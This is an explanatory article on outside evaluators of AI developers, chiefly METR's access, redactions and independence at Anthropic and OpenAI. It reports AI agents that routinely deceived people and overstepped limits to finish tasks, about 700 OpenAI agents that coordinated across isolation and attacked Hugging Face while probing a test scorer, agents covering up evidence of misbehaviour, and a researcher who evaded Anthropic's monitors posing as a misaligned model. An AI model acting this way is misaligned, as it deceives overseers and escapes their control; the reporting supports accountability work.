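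The staff's estimates were far higher than METR's. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice their figure for an earlier model a few months before. These numbers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR found them hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, which is why Anthropic's policy distinguishes the pace of progress from staff productivity.

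METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop the acceleration within a year. It was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more details.

### How well the estimate holds up

Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that one of the models in the data, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs often bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump is counted separately, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The jump would then account for roughly half a year's worth of the apparent progress, and Anthropic might not be able to repeat it soon.

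Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores were only the unredacted part of METR's evidence, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply and Ord's objection may both be right, but outsiders can't check the reply the way they can check the objection, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

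Some evidence is public, though. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic had been catching up, or because its models had been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, tests and models, and nearly every version still gave a speed-up of about twofold.

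None of these checks measures what kind of work has become faster. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to grade. The ability to choose a promising research direction is much harder to test and could be improving more slowly.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much. He also said METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions.

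On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 2 November, before METR published, it had written that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, which is compatible with a decision about the company's overall pace.

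Evaluators can check claims about past progress against records, but claims about future models depend on forecasts. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts, among other evidence it could not describe in public. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. The public therefore can't judge the basis for Anthropic's decision.

### Four companies in one assessment

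METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports start from the arguments Anthropic chose to make. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR instead set its own question, asking Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether the AI agents they used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Between 16 February and 16 March, METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. It also gathered non-public information from the companies, partly through questionnaires, about how they used and monitored their agents. It divided its question into three, as in a criminal investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence and results:

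| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of internal use | They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. |
| Motive: might they try something harmful? | Public and private reports of incidents, cheating in METR's tests, information about training | They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
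| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Information about models and monitoring, experiments on misleading reasoning, a three-week test inside Anthropic | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and it could fail. |

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

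The evaluators found that a "rogue" agent, one that runs without permission, need not be seeking power. It might be trying to finish a difficult task and ignoring the limits on how it may do so. This could still cause serious harm, especially if many agents do it at once.

METR graded each known incident on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, since a model may behave differently in real work. Relying mainly on real incidents makes the evidence more realistic, but it also makes it depend on what people noticed and reported, so a well-hidden incident would be missing from both the companies' records and METR's.

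The best evidence on safeguards came from a single company. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model and got past the monitors with modest effort. But METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning, as they can cover a model's written reasoning. METR therefore believed that models of that time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This conclusion holds only while models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks and the text reflects what they are doing.

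METR published the results of a similar test at OpenAI in October 2026. It has published none for Google or Meta, so its findings about their monitoring rely more on what the companies reported.

Each company also received a private report. According to METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. METR wrote that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. This makes the public report a better guide to METR's reasoning than the November assessment of Anthropic was. But participants could withdraw silently, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

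In an update to its supporters, METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far, though this is METR's own judgement. The report does cover models already in internal use, and METR can repeat the exercise at regular intervals instead of waiting for a launch.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Two months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. On 26 August, according to METR's *Featured Research*, METR published a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The earlier reviews of risk reports had dealt mostly with what might happen.

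METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed cooperation on this scale.

METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand the test's scorer, the program that marks their work, and less to steal the answers. This fits METR's finding in May that agents overstepped their limits to complete tasks or appear to complete them. It is also some evidence against the idea that the agents were seeking lasting power.

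METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its count of messages, because investigators have to infer a motive from what agents wrote and did. An agent's written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim. Investigators could test METR's explanation by, for example, running the agents again with a scorer whose workings the agents already knew. If the agents then stopped attacking, the explanation would be much stronger.

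The investigation also covered only one incident at one company, so it can't show how often agents elsewhere act this way. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as they protect other critical security systems. An investigator who arrives weeks after an incident has to rely on the records from those tools.

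## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish?

Outside evaluators need a developer's consent to see its internal records, and developers used to require confidentiality in return. METR explained in 2024 that it had tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to share its findings outside the companies. It asked people not to call these tests audits because it worried the public would assume that METR was overseeing the companies and would speak up if it saw something alarming.

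METR also thought that the companies' reluctance to share information limited its work more than any shortage of staff or expertise. Some kinds of scrutiny would have taken little of its time, such as commenting on a draft safety framework or placing one employee inside a company to observe its processes. By October 2026, METR had six employees working inside Anthropic. But developers still set the terms, which differ so much between agreements that readers can infer little from the label "embedded evaluator" about what an evaluator can find out or publish.

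### What evaluators promise in return for access

In February 2026, METR described its own confidentiality rules, which sort information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The strictest rules cover unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Nobody else at METR can read the model's outputs.

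The rules also limit what METR's staff say in public. They may point out that a company's published framework lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid saying that no company has a model close to a certain level of ability, because a listener could take that as inside knowledge. METR also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, since a few such denials would reveal what they can access.

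A developer would share much less with an organisation that leaked. But the confidentiality rules also mean that outsiders can't infer anything from METR's silence about a company, which could reflect a serious problem, a test in progress or no contact at all. What the public learns therefore depends on the publication rights that METR negotiates for each project.

Those rights have not improved steadily. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, Lucas Sato of METR told readers roughly what it had redacted: details of the checklist OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions.

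A year later, METR accepted worse terms when it and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose that OpenAI had made redactions.

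A hidden redaction is worse for readers than a visible one, because they can't tell whether the account is complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. They had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

Time on site also limits what evaluators can examine. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total after the company invited them back twice. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. One of them, Ryan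 Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more days, the researchers could have read more of the records themselves.

### METR's October 2026 proposal

On 14 October 2026, METR published a proposal for how developers could help it inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. METR suggested three investigations:

- Alignment: what incidents has the developer had internally, and could its training be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour?
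- Control: could the developer's internal agents get away with serious harm?
- Acceleration: how much is AI automation speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company?

An evaluator can't answer these questions by testing a finished model for two weeks. For instance, examining the rewards a company used and repeating parts of the training with different ones would help an evaluator find out whether training suppresses evidence. METR says that evaluators who run their own experiments should ideally get about as much access to code and computing systems as staff doing similar research. Mother Jones notes that this access includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

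METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried. Employees can contradict the official account more easily in private. Timely publication matters because a finding about a model is much less useful once the company has moved on to the next one. Openness about redactions and limits on access helps readers decide how much weight to give an evaluator's conclusion.

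METR did not demand the right to publish everything. It accepted that companies would redact, as long as it could tell readers about it.

### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, a day after METR's proposal. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

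Under the announced terms, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. METR promised to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

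So far METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

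SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which METR did not cover. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. A biology review is worth checking before publication because details of what a model can do might help an attacker, but redactions could remove those details. A requirement for approval also lets Anthropic hold back the whole review, including a finding that its safeguards are weak. Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

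Even METR can't see everything, according to Reuters, which reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network) were off limits. UA.News relayed a TechCrunch report that described the same three categories as information Anthropic can have METR remove from its publications. The difference matters because an evaluator can take into account what it has seen, even if it can't publish it.

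Architecture matters most of the three to METR's work. METR's confidence that Anthropic's monitors would catch a misbehaving model depends on models having to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. A new design could let a model do more of that reasoning internally, where the monitors can't read it. If METR can't look at the architecture, it must infer such a change from the model's behaviour or trust Anthropic to mention it.

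It's too early to tell how narrow the "narrowly defined" redactions will be. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed appeared in November, three weeks after the announcement, but that project had begun earlier, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it doesn't test the new terms. In the statement ETV Bharat published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the project "separate from the embedded third-party evaluators."

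A similar investigation under the new terms would reveal more about whether the permitted categories of redaction are narrow in practice. In November, Anthropic mostly removed information about why its research had sped up. METR should be able to publish much of that kind of evidence next time if redactions are really limited to customers, legal advice and architecture.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits an embedded evaluator's daily work quite well, but bank inspectors have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. If the two disagree about a redaction, METR can complain, but Anthropic makes the decision.

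### Four agreements at OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September. The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would also embed evaluators, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Three are well known in the field, and the fourth, Goodfire, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes information.

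| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, code, monitoring records and approved staff, for a team of six over four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; the monitoring system in a further assessment | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records |
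| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training, to help with debugging and alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an outside check. According to ITPro, OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. This arrangement may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less about whether they are already safe.

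METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, according to the OpenAI post quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The largest run is a sensible place to start, since it probably produces the most capable model, but METR can't follow a suspicion into another run unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines" in its October proposal. The terms of the second assessment, which covers the monitoring system, were only preliminary in November.

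Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim especially depends on good records. A reviewer who sees only selected models over agreed periods could confirm the claim for those periods but miss an attempt made a month earlier.

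OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it could make the company look bad. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

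This is better than the summer pilot, when evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions. But a company that wants to hide an embarrassing fact can often call it confidential, and the public can't check the real reason for the redaction. Apollo's right to explain the effects of a redaction is therefore more useful to readers than OpenAI's promise about its motives.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

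The most restrictive terms in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI concern conversations with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches its evaluators, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio.

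Apollo also can't freely publish what approved employees say. If an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week during training, Apollo would have to verify this independently, for example from the monitor's records, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but couldn't disclose that the monitor was off.

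This rule has some merit. Engineers can be wrong, or describe a plan that never went ahead, while an attested statement commits the company to a specific fact that someone could later show to be false. The rule would do little harm if evaluators could search the records freely. But OpenAI chooses which records they see, approves which employees they talk to, and decides whether to confirm what those employees say. An evaluator who doesn't get the relevant record can't use an engineer's tip without OpenAI's help.

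The differences are easiest to see next to METR's proposal:

| | METR's proposal | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Ideally, what an employee studying similar questions would have | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, with exclusions | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the contacts; statements need attestation or independent proof |
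| Publication | Timely | No veto for Anthropic on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | Disclosed to readers | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to the proposal on nearly every point, but Anthropic's programme is not more open in every respect. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while Apollo can publish its own conclusions about OpenAI, subject to redactions. OpenAI also signed up four organisations at once, whereas Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage in October.

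### The dispute over Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Evaluators can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists, and they often learn of one from a chance remark or an old message.

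Mowshowitz viewed the agreements more favourably, though he agreed that they fell short of the pledge. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to act. But he noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

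OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and had a way to obtain statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

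OpenAI is right that the field has no settled standard, but it chose a narrower model knowing that a broader one existed. METR had published its proposal a month earlier, Anthropic had announced its terms, and OpenAI's footnote compares its plans with METR's. The narrower model might be prudent for a first attempt, especially for a company that had just had several security failures, and Apollo itself called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. It still isn't what Altman promised, because an employee investigating a safety problem can usually ask a colleague about it without checking with the company first.

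OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

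Korbak's opinion deserves attention because he had seen from the inside what evaluators ask for. But the three employees' concern about the programme and their dismissals don't by themselves establish that OpenAI was punishing them for supporting outside scrutiny.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make interviews less useful. Employees who have just seen three safety colleagues lose their jobs could be more careful about what they tell an outsider, particularly when the company knows about the conversation. OpenAI's system of approved contacts makes this problem worse, and the private interviews METR has requested would reduce it.

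### Trade secrets and the evidence readers need

Developers have real secrets to protect. Someone familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that, to assess a risk, an evaluator may need information the company considers crucial intellectual property. For instance, a description of a new training method could show why a model has become more dangerous, but it could also help a rival build a similar one.

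McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions on safety as well as business grounds. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and so worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument if fast progress is dangerous. But a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence about fast progress, and it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest.

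The companies also fear that evaluators who work on their premises could pass secrets to competitors. That is a good reason for background checks, company laptops and escorts, but a much weaker one for controlling what evaluators publish, since someone who intends to leak a secret won't put it in a report the company reads first.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues for publishing more. She points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She also thinks people can't develop good safety standards if they have to rely on judgements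 they can't inspect.

An AI evaluator's verdict is harder to trust without its evidence than an accountant's is. Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants follow established rules that other accountants understand. METR has no such rules for deciding whether AI is accelerating research. It wrote in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another competent researcher might disagree with METR about the same evidence, but would need to see it first.

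How much a redaction matters to the public depends on what it removes. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

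Doubling was part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. From the private wording, a reader could have seen that the company was close to its own limit and asked how it had resolved the doubt, but the public wording showed only that the company claimed to be below the limit. The argument about trade secrets hardly applies here, because the missing sentence contains no method that would have helped a rival train a model, and METR later published the more precise figure of 1.97.

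Commercial sensitivity is a much better reason to withhold the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as computing power and data, which Anthropic also redacted, as thezvi pointed out. A detailed account of how Anthropic was getting around them could be very useful to a competitor. But readers would also want this evidence most, because it bears on what happens next. The public test scores can't replace it because they show how fast models have improved, not what might slow them down.

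In such cases a developer can still let readers know what kind of evidence is missing. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they can tell that the published evidence isn't the whole case. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

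A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation in private and publish whether it agreed. Anthropic's third tier would allow this, but METR is the only organisation in it.

Developers can also publish more themselves. Mowshowitz reported on 28 November that OpenAI had released data on its models' perplexity over time, which he called "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so the data gives outsiders some evidence of how quickly the underlying models are improving without revealing to competitors how OpenAI trained them. McCandlish had written on 5 November that Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks.

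## Can an evaluator be independent of a company it advises or tests?

The right to publish is worth much less if an evaluator has its own reasons to go easy on a company. The evaluator may take the company's money or need its permission to keep working. Its staff may have worked at the company, or hope to. The two organisations may share funders, and their staff may share friends and beliefs. The evaluator may also be judging something it helped to write. Fixing one of these problems can create another. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies, so it relies on donors, and critics now object to those donors.

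*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy for deciding which conflicts matter. Staff list every potential conflict of the people working on a risk assessment, along with how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The test rightly concerns trust, since readers can rarely observe bias directly, but METR's own staff have to guess how the outsider would react.

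### Accenture, Goodfire and company money

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's safeguards, assess its models' alignment and attack the models to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but thought the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

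Accenture could easily do without the fee. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Neither company has said that Anthropic's whole $1 billion would go to Accenture, but even if it did, the fee would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue.

The other business between Accenture and Anthropic is a bigger problem. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The partnership is partly meant to get more businesses to use Anthropic's products. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If Faculty found something alarming about Claude, the finding could put off Accenture's clients and raise doubts about a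 tool that Accenture's own staff depend on. When NPR asked about this conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, came out the same day as the Accenture announcement. Its more than 100 signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI and Charles Foster of METR, all in a personal capacity. They said that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, and that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them". They also opposed any payment that depends on the findings, and asked for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

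The letter doesn't name Accenture, and it doesn't forbid a company from paying its evaluator. Anthropic's fee could therefore meet the letter's conditions if it doesn't depend on what Faculty finds. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is much harder to reconcile with those conditions.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave a different definition of independence. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it does not depend on Anthropic financially. But a firm that could survive losing Anthropic's business may still prefer to keep it, and Anthropic's definition, unlike the letter, does not cover that case.

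Some of the signatories work for nonprofits that would face less competition if large consulting firms were excluded. That is a reason to examine their rule carefully, though the United States adopted a similar rule for accountants after a major scandal.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a less clear-cut position. Its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has its stake or any control over Goodfire.

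Goodfire's independence matters little if it is only helping OpenAI debug its models. It would matter if OpenAI used the results to persuade the public that its models were safe, and OpenAI did announce Goodfire as an embedded assessor. OpenAI could avoid confusion by calling this work consulting and reserving "assessment" for work meant mainly for people outside the company.

AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, but it does require disclosure of a competitor's stake. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Someone with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

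### What METR gives up to keep its access

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. METR's founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the group was then open to such donations, provided that they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers.

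METR uses the companies' models for free, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this amounts to payment, because use of the models is the main product these companies sell and METR's share could be worth millions of dollars. Free use does save METR money, so this limited argument is sound.

METR could address part of this problem by publishing the market value of what it receives, or by paying the normal price for what it uses in research that isn't part of an evaluation. It can better afford this after recently raising $71 million, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). But unreleased models have no market price, and METR can get them only from their developers.

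METR disclosed that its work with such models, together with the free computing, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR described what this had meant in practice. It wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and listed several effects besides letting companies withdraw silently:

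- It set "a relatively high bar" for deciding which redactions to contest.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Companies also removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and METR told readers only about the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR nevertheless wrote that it stood by its claims and conclusions.

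There are good reasons to believe METR's main conclusion, that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which a company is unlikely to want to read. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR says it made only minor changes for accuracy or to add information. In November METR also published its finding about the pace of Anthropic's research, even though Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for the industry to slow down, as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out.

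The omissions are harder to assess, because leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice only if favourable claims have to meet the same standard, and readers can't check whether they did. The lack of comparisons is more serious, because readers get little help working out which of the four companies watches its agents least carefully, and naming that company might push it to improve. The report's conclusions about the industry are probably sound, but METR probably treated the weakest company more kindly than it would have if it hadn't needed to be invited back.

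New evaluators may have even more reason to be agreeable. Anthropic said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that its right to approve their reports applies while the two sides establish a working relationship. A new evaluator would therefore have to get on well with Anthropic before publishing without its approval.

The best remedy is access that a company can't withdraw because of a bad report, for instance under a multi-year contract. The open letter asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 does not solve this problem, because a checklist for one evaluation can't remove the evaluator's hope of being asked to do the next. To address omissions, METR could show a second organisation the claims it left out and let that organisation report whether including them would have changed the overall assessment.

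### People who move between companies and evaluators

METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre where some AI company staff also work, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

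Bak-Coleman found that AEF-1's checklist misses many such ties. Its employment question covers only work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so people who left last month or are considering a job offer can answer "no". One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR answered "no" to that question. METR did disclose the talks in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His previous job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

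Scientific journals usually also ask about the recent past. PNAS, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period with little added burden, because people would have to disclose their old jobs but could still do the work.

Requiring evaluators to stay away from the companies they evaluate would make it much harder to find qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have encountered those they evaluate. If METR barred everyone who had recently worked for a frontier developer, it might lose the people who best understand how training works and where a company might hide a problem.

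A former employee could also be biased in either direction. Someone who left over a safety dispute may be tougher on the company than a stranger would be, while someone who left on good terms, still owns shares or wants to return may be more lenient. The effect of job talks is more predictable, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the company has a reason to please it. METR could take anyone in such talks off the assessment until the talks end. A milder option would be the heart specialists' rule, under which the evaluator could explain how the company works but have no say in the verdict.

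### David Sacks and the question of who funds METR

METR drew political criticism in September 2026 after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it as an example of an embedded evaluator. AFP reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This reply addresses direct payment but not the ties to investors and staff that Sacks criticized.

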